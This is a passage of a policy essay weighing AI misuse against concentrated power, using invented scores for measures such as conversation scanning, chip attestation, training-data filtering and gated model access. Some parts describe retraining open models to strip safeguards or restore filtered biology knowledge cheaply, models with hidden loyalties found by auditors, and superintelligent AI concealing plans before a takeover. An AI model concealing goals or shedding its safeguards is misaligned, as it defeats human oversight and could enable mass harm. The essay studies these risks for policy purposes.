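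The United States had a similar argument about encryption in the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, and the receiving chip tested this block with a checksum of only 16 bits. A random forgery would pass about once in 65,536 attempts, so a computer could easily find one that worked. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

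Also in 1994, Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that the police could tap them. That mandate lasted, and Ball notes that it helped hackers linked to China get into American telecommunications systems, in an intrusion that became public in 2024. The dispute over encryption has continued too. The messaging service Signal may leave Canada over encryption and data-retention rules in another bill, C-22, according to the title of a November 2026 podcast episode by Geist.

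These cases support Ball's warning about security better than his prediction about evasion. The wiretap mandate gave foreign spies a way into the phone system, but most people kept using ordinary telephones. Clipper was easier to evade because anyone with a computer could run other encryption software. Only a few companies can make leading AI chips, so a mandate on those chips would be harder to evade. A government that abused it would therefore have more power over users than Clipper could have given it.

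#### The case for privacy-preserving attestation

Advocates of attestation reply that a chip can prove something useful without revealing what its owner is doing. Gomes supports Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal to put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules. The system could combine measurements from many chips into one statement, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. The public could inspect the design, and a group of states could control the rules so that no government could change them alone.

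Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would sign a record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorized copying. Chips would also report their compliance periodically and face restrictions on what they can do if they fail to report. Chips without an internet connection could check a licence locally and renew it later.

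This answers much of Ball's objection about surveillance, but a count of operations doesn't show whether a chip was used for vaccine research or for work on a weapon. Ball was criticizing chips meant to detect malicious use, which would have to examine the computation itself. So the design that protects privacy can help enforce limits on large training runs, but it can't replace the scanning of conversations. The reporting requirement also lets whoever receives the reports shut off the chips by refusing to accept them. Giving several states joint control makes this less likely, as long as those states don't have the same opponents.

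The technology was only partly ready in 2026. Some ordinary processors already contain a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that other software on the machine can't read or alter. These environments can protect small models, but the largest models need graphics chips. In tests that Gomes cites, graphics chips ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors on average. Another study found that data passed between the two kinds of chip without encryption. Researchers have prototypes that prevent copying or let a sealed program move safely between machines. Full FlexHEG protection would mostly have to wait for new chips, and its designers concede that early versions may have to be less secure or enforce simpler rules.

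Gomes thinks getting manufacturers to adopt the technology is a bigger obstacle than making it work. Adoption depends heavily on Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, which makes them. For the largest models, though, incomplete protection for graphics chips looks like at least as serious an obstacle. Even if both problems were solved, old chips would stay in use for years.

### Scoring the layers

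All the figures here are invented, the values of c are guesses, and the results are in percentage points of risk removed. Suppose that 50 per cent of misuse risk runs through closed models, and that scanning with careful human review stops 30 per cent of that. Compared with no monitoring, m for scanning is then 15 per cent. Sending every flag to the police is unlikely to stop more attacks, because officers couldn't follow up most of the names, so m stays the same while c rises. If 10 per cent of misuse risk comes from groups that rent large amounts of computing, and usage records expose 20 per cent of them, m for cloud monitoring is 2 per cent. Chips that report totals would also cover privately owned data centres, which might raise m to 3 per cent. Chips that inspect every computation would reach open models as well, so their m in the table is 20 per cent.

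| Layer | m | c | Misuse 3%, concentration 1% | Misuse 1%, concentration 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer scans conversations, people review flags | 15% | 4% | +0.41 | +0.03 |
| Developer scans conversations, police get every flag | 15% | 15% | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Cloud company records large workloads | 2% | 1% | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Chips report totals only | 3% | 3% | +0.06 | −0.06 |
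| Chips inspect every computation | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | −1.00 |

Someone who mainly fears concentrated power can just about accept scanning by developers, but only if c stays below 5 per cent. A law that let officials search the conversations freely would push c well above that. Automatic reporting is worse than human review, both for this person and for someone who mainly fears misuse. Cloud records have little effect on either misuse or the concentration of power.

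Inspection by chips removes the most misuse, but even the person who mainly fears misuse does better with scanning by developers. That could change if attackers moved to open models. If only a tenth of misuse risk remained in closed models, scanning would remove just 3 per cent of misuse risk, and its value to that person would fall from 0.41 points to 0.05. Inspection by chips would still be worth 0.20 points if it remained as effective, so that person would start to favour it, although it is the measure the other person fears most.

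## Redesigning a measure so that it helps against both risks

The two people in the tables disagree about inspection by chips because the feature that would catch attackers is also the one a government could abuse. Other measures are easier to fix. A *bridging design* is a version of a measure that helps under one threat model without doing harm under the other. To make one, a designer can put the defence somewhere other than the model, change the model or how its developer releases it, or limit what the gatekeeper may do. Any of these changes might let some attackers through, so the designer has to consider the lost protection against misuse as well as the reduction in the gatekeeper's power.

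### Moving the defence away from the model

An attacker with a capable model still has to break into a network or grow a virus, and people other than the model's developer can stop him at that stage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and divides it into avoidance, defence and remedy. If a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails to a company's staff, the company can respond without anyone having to control the AI model. It can hide the staff's contact details so that he doesn't know whom to target, train them to recognize his messages, and plant false documents among the real ones so that whatever he steals is worth less.

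Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on the models themselves to weaken as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar argument by comparing AI with uranium. Suppose the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective every year. She thinks export controls on chips can slow the few projects that build the most advanced models, but can't keep a fixed capability,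 such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, away from terrorists for long.

Toner accepts that the danger is real, and she criticizes opponents of restrictions who show that restrictions won't work and stop there. She wants governments to use the adaptation buffer, the months before a new capability spreads, to prepare for it. Against cyberattacks, they could help power companies and other operators rework their security, and get new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve outbreak detection and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

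A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability for a limited time, which Toner supports, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that defenders can start sooner. In the earlier example of open models, a year's delay removed 12 of the public's 18 months of exposure. Getting the defences ready in 12 months instead of 24 would also remove 12 months, without creating a new gatekeeper for AI models. A six-month delay would then remove the remaining six.

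### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They identify three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts people because of harms that officials expect but nobody has demonstrated.
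- It burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. The June order that took Fable 5 offline had all three. A law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders would also be precautionary, and it would inconvenience honest scientists, but legislators would have debated and passed it.

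These marks help estimate c, because when officials act without new legislation, legislators have had no chance to limit the power those officials are using. They don't help estimate m, and an extraordinary measure can still be worth adopting if it prevents enough misuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw much of their evidence for resilience from the history of computer security. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and distributing patches faster solved the problem without restricting access to computers. For years, everyone has had free access to tools that find flaws far faster than a person can, and these tools have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. This precedent is weaker than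 it looks, since those tools only found flaws, whereas Mythos Preview also carried out whole simulated attacks.

They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Resilience requires legislators to fund it and many agencies to work together, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government does badly. But a president acting alone can restrict an AI company, and the burden falls mainly on the company. Anyone negotiating a policy therefore runs the risk that legislators will drop a restriction in return for better defences and then never pay for them.

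### When attacks outpace defence

Even a government that pays for defences may not get them in time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can use a new capability without the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. A hospital trying to defend itself usually has to go through that process. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent attacks that do enormous damage. She is pessimistic about how the world would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years.

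If a defence programme shortened the 24 months of preparation by only three, it would remove three months of exposure, while the year-long restriction would remove 12. Replacing the restriction with that programme would give up three-quarters of the protection. The case for replacing restrictions with resilience therefore depends on how quickly people can build the defence, and it is much stronger for software than for vaccines.

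Screening DNA orders can start sooner than a vaccine programme, and it works whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. But if the screening software looks for known dangerous sequences, it may miss a virus that AI has designed from scratch.

Defences outside the model can also concentrate power. A DNA company that screens its orders can refuse a customer, and officials could track an outbreak by collecting everybody's phone locations. These powers are easier to limit than control over a general-purpose model. A company that refuses to make a virus gene has no power over a newspaper or a political party, and officials can detect many diseases by testing sewage, which doesn't identify anyone.

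### Releasing a model in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes in *Beyond the Binary* that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a *sandbox*, a closed environment for experimenting without receiving the weights.

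Restricted downloads are the weak point because every additional researcher who downloads a model makes a leak more likely. Bernardi and colleagues note that when Meta gave researchers its Llama model on request, someone leaked the weights online within about a week. A sandbox avoids the risk of leaks but still has a gatekeeper, its operator, who can watch the research and end it.

Tiers reduce concentrated power mainly by leaving harmless models unrestricted, so they may do little about the most capable ones. The think tank itself asks whether some models will eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, and says that withholding them from most of the world may be the safest course. A few organisations would then still control the strongest systems, and the concern about concentrated power would remain.

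### Filtering dangerous material from training data

A developer who wants to publish a model can try to keep it from learning anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers compiled a list of terms from 24,453 biology documents that could help with both medicine and weapons. Their strict filter removed every training document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a second AI system reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. This check used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

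The researchers then gave the models biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models couldn't compare the answers side by side, they did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce their general abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the kind of material they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after the original training.

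However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could undo the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100. The attacker would need suitable documents and some skill in training models, which not everyone has. But once one person puts a restored copy online, everybody else can download it, and people have already published thousands of open models retrained to ignore their safeguards.

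Filtering also leaves a model able to use information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a summary of a relevant scientific paper, the models answered questions about it well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. No defence they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. If the documents are easy to find, though, the attacker could read them without the model, so the model would add less danger.

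#### What later tests found

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the reduction was only about 30-fold. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The 7,000 figure measures how little medicine the model learned from filtered data, not how hard it would be for an attacker to train it in medicine afterwards.

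Maiwald's team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured that loss for AI models of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. The effect varied widely between viruses. The largest model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly any worse for the family that includes influenza. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80.

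Results for larger language models are mixed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers tried it on gpt-oss. They think it works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, a distinction the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also makes. They doubt that it can separate hacking from computer security, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

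#### One model with removable parts

Filtering alone limits what a model can tell any user, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that puts most of what a model learns about a sensitive subject into a small module, which the developer can later remove. A single training run can therefore produce one version with virology and another without it. In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, removing a module worked about as well as filtering.

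A developer could then publish the weights without the virology module and let approved laboratories use the complete model. The gatekeeper would control access to virology but not to translation or programming, which would satisfy both Gladstein and people who fear biological weapons. The evidence is still limited, because Roland and colleagues tested only models with up to 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 500 times as large. Their simulated attacker also retrained the models on only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in the Deep Ignorance tests.

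The danger threshold scored earlier held back dangerous open models for a year and had an m of 33 per cent. If developers instead publish filtered versions and somebody posts a restored copy after two months, the delay is two months instead of 12, and m falls to about 6 per cent. If c is 2 per cent, filtering is worth 0.15 percentage points to the person who mainly fears misuse, compared with 0.90 for the threshold. To the other person, filtering is worth roughly nothing, compared with 0.03 for the threshold.

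So neither person should accept filtering in place of an enforceable threshold. Filtering makes more sense as a way for a developer to pass the danger test. Testers would try to restore the filtered knowledge, as an attacker would, and approve publication if the model remained harmless.

### Limiting the gatekeeper

Some measures need a gatekeeper whatever the technology. In those cases the designer can limit how the gatekeeper uses its power.

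Having several approvers can protect against both risks. Suppose a single official catches 90 per cent of dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of honest ones. Three equally competent officials deciding by majority would catch about 97 per cent of dangerous applicants and reject about 3 per cent of honest ones. This improvement depends on the officials making their mistakes independently. If one president can dismiss all three, they will tend to reject the same opponents, and the extra officials will add little protection. The government, the legislature's opposition and a court could each appoint one official instead.

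Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot, but they also help an attacker tailor an application. The gatekeeper can reduce that problem by publishing who qualifies and why it refuses people, while keeping secret how it detects forged documents.

Allowing appeals weakens protection against misuse only slightly if the refusal stays in force until someone else has reviewed it. Honest applicants then have to wait, so the reviewer needs a deadline. A hospital that wins its appeal after a year, for example, has lost the whole benefit of early access.

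Warrants matter most for monitoring. A developer could keep scanning conversations for planned attacks, but officials would need a judge's approval to search stored conversations for anything else. This would slow some investigations. An emergency exception would help, provided officials had to justify each use to a judge afterwards.

If a power has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas otherwise its opponents would need a majority to end it. The US Congress put an expiry date of 2005 on the part of the Patriot Act that the National Security Agency later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed it several times. In 2015, two years after a leak had revealed the collection, another deadline forced a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. It let the underlying power lapse in 2020. The expiry date helped, but only after someone had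 broken the secrecy. An expiry date can also remove protection too early, if legislators can't agree on a renewal while the capability is still dangerous.

### Training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup

The coup report by Davidson and colleagues also proposes limits on the AI systems themselves. Developers would train them to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, bypass a developer's security, or give another model secret loyalties. No single person could command enough military AI systems to seize power. Large groups of autonomous weapons would need orders from several people, and a court might be able to veto those orders.

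Such rules are difficult to write because many steps towards a coup look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and someone repairing a computer system has to look for its weaknesses, as an attacker would. Rules strict enough to stop every plotter would also obstruct much ordinary work. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest allowing some ambiguous requests but recording them, so that reviewers can check whether the requests fit the person's job.

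Tests of a model's behaviour can miss a secret loyalty, so auditors need to look inside the model. In one experiment the report describes, a team that could only ask a model questions failed to find the model's hidden objective, while every team with access to the training data found it. The report recommends giving outside auditors that data and, ideally, the training code. Developers should also split the work of building a model among several teams and record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, which would reveal later tampering.

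The most dangerous insider is a senior executive with access to an AI model without safeguards. The report suggests that developers avoid making such models where they can, or require several people to approve their use.

These rules sacrifice almost no protection against terrorists, because a model's refusal to help a general doesn't help terrorists. Sharing dangerous capabilities with auditors and legislators adds people who might misuse or leak them, but the added risk is small if the group is small. If each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the capability, moving from one holder to five adds about 0.4 percentage points of misuse risk and ends one person's exclusive control.

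### Who enforces the limits on a strong gatekeeper

Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, because a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own, and legislators or rival officials would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards that removed the opportunity could prevent the attempt. Before anyone knows who will be in a position to take over, even powerful people have a reason to want protection from everybody else.

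The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some reason to doubt the point about contracts. The department punished the company for refusing new terms, and nine months after the original threat, the courts still hadn't settled whether that was lawful. If a gatekeeper can ignore a limit for that long, it may no longer need to obey the limit.

Limits are therefore more reliable if they work without anyone having to confront the gatekeeper. Once a power has expired, employees and companies have a legal reason to refuse orders that rely on it. If three institutions each hold part of a key, none of them can use it alone. A training rule can make a model refuse even when its operator has dismissed everyone who might have objected, as long as the operator can't retrain it. A right to sue is still worth having, but it becomes less useful as the gatekeeper grows more powerful.

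None of these limits stops a government that already controls the army, the courts and the companies. They have to be in place before a government gains that control, while the people they protect can still vote for them.

### Rewriting the six-month government gate

The gate under which officials chose a model's users by secret criteria for six months had a clear sign flip. Its m was 18 per cent, 15 from denying attackers the model and 3 from repairs, and its c was 20 per cent. Four changes can remove the sign flip:

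1. Make the gate expire after four months unless the legislature votes to extend it. Denying access now removes 10 per cent of the risk and the repairs remove 4, so m falls to 14 per cent.
2. Publish the criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow an appeal. Suppose that attackers who exploit the criteria cost 1 percentage point of m.
3. Require two out of three independently appointed officials to agree on each decision. To be cautious, leave m unchanged, although three officials should make fewer mistakes than one.
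4. Admit small hospitals and utilities, and pay people to install the repairs. If the approved defenders now protect 60 per cent of likely targets instead of 40, and repair three-quarters of the dangerous flaws in them instead of half, the repairs remove 9 per cent of the risk instead of 4.

The table shows the running result after each change, in percentage points of risk removed. The values of c are guesses, as before.

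| Version of the gate | m | c | Misuse 3%, concentration 1% | Misuse 1%, concentration 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 18% | 20% | +0.34 | −0.42 |
| Expires after four months | 14% | 14% | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| Published criteria and appeal | 13% | 9% | +0.30 | −0.14 |
| Three independent approvers | 13% | 5% | +0.34 | −0.02 |
| More defenders, funded repairs | 18% | 5% | +0.49 | +0.03 |

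The first three changes limit the gatekeeper. Together, they leave the person who mainly fears misuse no better or worse off. They account for nearly all of the other person's gain but still leave that person slightly below zero. Paying for repairs then makes the gate worthwhile for both.

The original gate would also improve if the government spent the same money on repairs. With equally good repairs, its m would be about 22 per cent, and the person who mainly fears misuse would gain 0.45 points. The rewritten gate is still slightly better for that person, and far better for the other person, who would lose 0.38 points even under the repaired original.

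The result depends on the approvers being independent. If the president can replace all three and c stays at 9 per cent, the person who mainly fears concentrated power loses 0.09 points even with the repairs. That person should therefore ask who appoints the approvers and who can dismiss them before agreeing to the gate.

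## Where no design serves both sides, and how to choose then

The rewritten gate relied on independent approvers and quick repairs, which many measures don't have. Someone who thinks concentrated power is three times as dangerous as misuse gains from a measure only if its c is less than a third of its m, and for some measures no redesign can make c that low.

### A map of the measures

So far, c has combined state and corporate power. The map separates them because a redesign can shift power from officials to executives. The percentages are the values of m from earlier sections, and most of them are invented.

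| Measure | Misuse | State power | Corporate power | Best redesign | Conflict that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-only ban on open weights | No change | Small rise | Rises for closed-model companies | Use it only when a US company would publish a dangerous model first | None: both people reject it |
| Full ban on open weights by the US and China | Falls 33% | Large rise | Large rise | Danger threshold | Startups and small countries lose harmless models |
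| Danger threshold by the US and China | Falls 33% | Rises | Small rise | Independent testers | The two governments still control the test |
| Filtered training data | Falls 6% | Little change | Little change | Use it to help a model pass a danger test | Attackers can undo it cheaply |
| Government-grade security for three companies | Falls 10% | Small rise | Little change | Add audits for secret loyalties | The government may be able to protect only one company |
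| One national project | Falls 16% | Large rise | Large rise for whoever runs it | Several secured companies | Same as above |
| Company-run early access | Falls 5–10% | Little change | Rises | Fixed end date and funded repairs | Biological defences take years |
| Official-run gate for six months | Falls 18% | Large rise | Rises for approved companies | Expiry, appeals, independent approvers, funded repairs | A president may control the approvers |
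| State off switch | Falls 0–5% | Rises | Falls | A statute with a severity scale | Officials must judge severity quickly |
| Identity checks on large compute customers | Falls 3% | Small rise | Rises for owners of data centres | Include company-owned data centres | Cheaper training forces the threshold down |
| Identity checks on every user | Falls 5% | Rises | Rises | Check only users who want dangerous capabilities | Dissidents lose anonymity if the check stays universal |
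| Identity checks for dangerous capabilities | Falls 4% | Small rise | Small rise | Reasons and appeals | Attackers with clean records pass |
| Developers scan conversations | Falls 15% | Rises if officials can search | Rises | Human review and warrants | Attackers can move to open models |
| Cloud companies record large workloads | Falls 2% | Small rise | Small rise | High threshold | Very little |
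| Chips report totals | Falls 3% | Rises | Rises for chip companies | Joint control by several states | Someone can still shut chips off |
| Chips inspect every computation | Falls 20% | Very large rise | Rises for chip companies | Report totals and scan hosted models | Neither catches an attacker running a small open model |

Several of these conflicts disappear when a government picks a narrower measure, such as checking only users who want dangerous capabilities. The harder conflicts arise under four conditions, and a measure can meet more than one of them.

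### When a redesign cannot remove the conflict

#### The capability favours attackers and runs on cheap hardware

Suppose a model that runs on an ordinary laptop can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and someone has already put it online. No developer or cloud company sees the novice's requests. If he still has to order DNA, the supplier can stop him without anyone watching his laptop. But if he can make the DNA at home with cheap equipment, the government can stop him reliably only by inspecting what private computers are doing.

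On the earlier figures, inspection by chips has a c of 40 per cent and an m of 20 per cent. The person who mainly fears concentrated power could accept a c of at most about 7 per cent. The other person could accept up to 60 per cent, and would have good reason to support inspection if nothing else worked.

Kimi K3 doesn't meet this condition, because it is far too large for a laptop and defenders can use it too.

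#### One release cannot be undone

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model, and testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that it would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. If more testing could settle the question in six months, both sides might accept the delay. But the testers can't build the weapon to find out, so they may be no more certain after six months. Extending the delay indefinitely would then suppress a probably harmless model, while publishing the model would risk a mistake that nobody could correct.

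A ban may be hard to reverse too. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that open models almost certainly lose money, and that companies publish them because of overinvestment in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's lead, the prestige of open development, and lax regulation. It also argues that a Chinese company probably wouldn't publish a model that beat Claude and GPT. If the essay is right, developers who stopped publishing during a two-year ban might never resume. Open releases could also stop without a ban, which would leave a few companies in control with no law to repeal.

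US businesses that rely on open models have not taken their access for granted. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve it (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

#### Defences take longer than anyone would let the gate last

Suppose a country needs 36 months to prepare vaccines against a new kind of pathogen, but open models will have the dangerous capability after six, leaving it exposed for 30 months. If half of misuse risk comes from open models, each month a restriction delays them removes about 1.7 per cent of misuse risk (m). The rewritten gate had a hypothetical c of 5 per cent over four months, or 1.25 per cent a month. If this restriction raises c at the same rate, c is three-quarters of m however long the restriction lasts.

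A four-month restriction is worth +0.15 percentage points to the person who mainly fears misuse and −0.08 to the person who mainly fears concentrated power. For a 30-month restriction, the values are +1.13 and −0.63. Shortening the restriction therefore reduces the disagreement but can't end it. The rewritten gate worked because repairs were quick, but a country without a vaccine can't develop one and vaccinate its population in four months.

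#### The only capable enforcer is the actor people fear

The current US system, with its classified benchmark and unpublished review framework, is a real example for anyone who fears the American president. Open questions about the system include which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

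An independent body could in principle do the reviewing, but it would need access to classified material, and the president's officials decide who gets that access. So someone who mainly fears the president can't get independent approvers without the president's cooperation.

The joint danger threshold has the same problem internationally, because only the US and Chinese governments could enforce it. A country that fears both has nobody else to turn to. The two governments also may not cooperate with each other. After the November chip rule, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and breaking agreements between the two countries, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

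### How experts and the public weigh the two risks

When no redesign works, the decision depends on how the danger of misuse compares with that of concentrated power. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated them almost equally. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 18 per cent for centralized power if governments and companies carry on as usual. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimates fell to 12 and 11 per cent. Among the experts, 26.8 per cent listed weapons and cyberattacks as one of their three greatest concerns, and 23.5 per cent listed centralized power.

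On these figures, the break-even ratio of c to m is about 1.17 without safeguards and 1.09 with them. The original six-month gate, with its secret criteria, has a ratio of 1.11, so it passes on the estimates without safeguards and fails on those with them. Without safeguards, taking opposite ends of the estimates' confidence intervals gives a break-even ratio from 0.6 to 2.3, so even inspection by chips could pass or fail.

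The survey's definition of catastrophe includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and its definition of centralized power includes inequality. The experts might have answered differently if the definitions had covered only mass death and lasting dictatorship.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts from May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw a 5 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That figure includes catastrophes caused by AI that escapes human control as well as by misuse. The median expert also saw roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The second outcome is more likely but less deadly, so comparing the two requires a judgement about severity.

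The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed about 350 experts on international affairs. Three-quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70 per cent thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. The respondents also named regulatory capture and democratic backsliding among their top concerns. Transferring control over access to AI from the state to companies would therefore not reassure many of them.

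### What researchers write about openness and security

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for common ground between AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms such as discrimination, and AI safety, which mostly studies technical failures and dangerous capabilities. They collected 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields. The ethics papers came from two conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier dataset plus the work of 35 laboratories and other researchers.

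An AI model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The 95.4 per cent of papers that scored below 3 on both counted as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined the fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence. Another 59 combined the concerns and discussed the disagreements (critical bridging), and 32 attacked the other field's position (radical confrontation).

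A second model then sorted the risks and remedies in those 163 papers into 15 themes. Openness against security was the only theme whose share of papers differed significantly between the three groups. According to the paper's appendix, 24 per cent of the coexistence papers and 15 per cent of the bridging papers dealt with malicious use of AI systems. None of the confrontational papers did, but 19 per cent of them dealt with concentrated power.

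That 19 per cent is only six of the 32 confrontational papers. Of those 32, 26 came from AI ethics, so the gap may partly reflect what that field studies, though no theme differed significantly between the fields as a whole. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the first model's scores on 272 papers, but agreement became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. They did not independently check the second model's work.

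They conclude that the dispute over openness is really about how much central control is justified, and that technical answers are still missing. They deliberately leave out goals that may be incompatible, so their optimism about bridging the dispute doesn't extend to the four conditions above. They suggest separating disagreements about facts from conflicts of values. In the break-even formula, the values of m and c are questions of fact, while how bad a dictatorship is compared with an epidemic is partly a question of values.

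### Waiting for a small disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but readily overreacts once they begin. He concludes that campaigners should use their political capital to push for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test, because such a system would hide its plans until it was ready. Hacking with open models doesn't meet it, because the government would act long before the internet collapsed, though criminals might do billions of dollars of damage first. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed nobody, and he argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes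 them a thousand times as effective. If an AI-assisted anthrax attack killed two people, he expects the government would panic and "ban everything".

Alexander states the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI's boost to attackers' effectiveness grows from twofold to a thousandfold. That growth takes nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. If AI-assisted attacks happen at random about once every two years, the chance of no attack, and so no warning, in those three years is e^−1.5, or about 22 per cent. If effectiveness doubles every two months, the chance is about 47 per cent.

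He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. The second reply is weak, because a government frightened by hacking may regulate only hacking. The benchmark in Trump's June order, for instance, doesn't cover biology.

A warning can also fail if investigators don't discover that the attacker used AI, which may happen if he ran the model on his own machine. It can also fail if capabilities jump between releases, as they did in cyber in April 2026. The first dangerous open model may then already be far beyond twofold, and a later ban can't recall it.

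Forecasters don't expect AI to cause a disaster large enough to serve as a major warning soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 per cent chance of such an event by 2031. A smaller event might be enough of a warning and could come sooner, but the forecasters disagreed about whether warnings would lead to protective rules in time.

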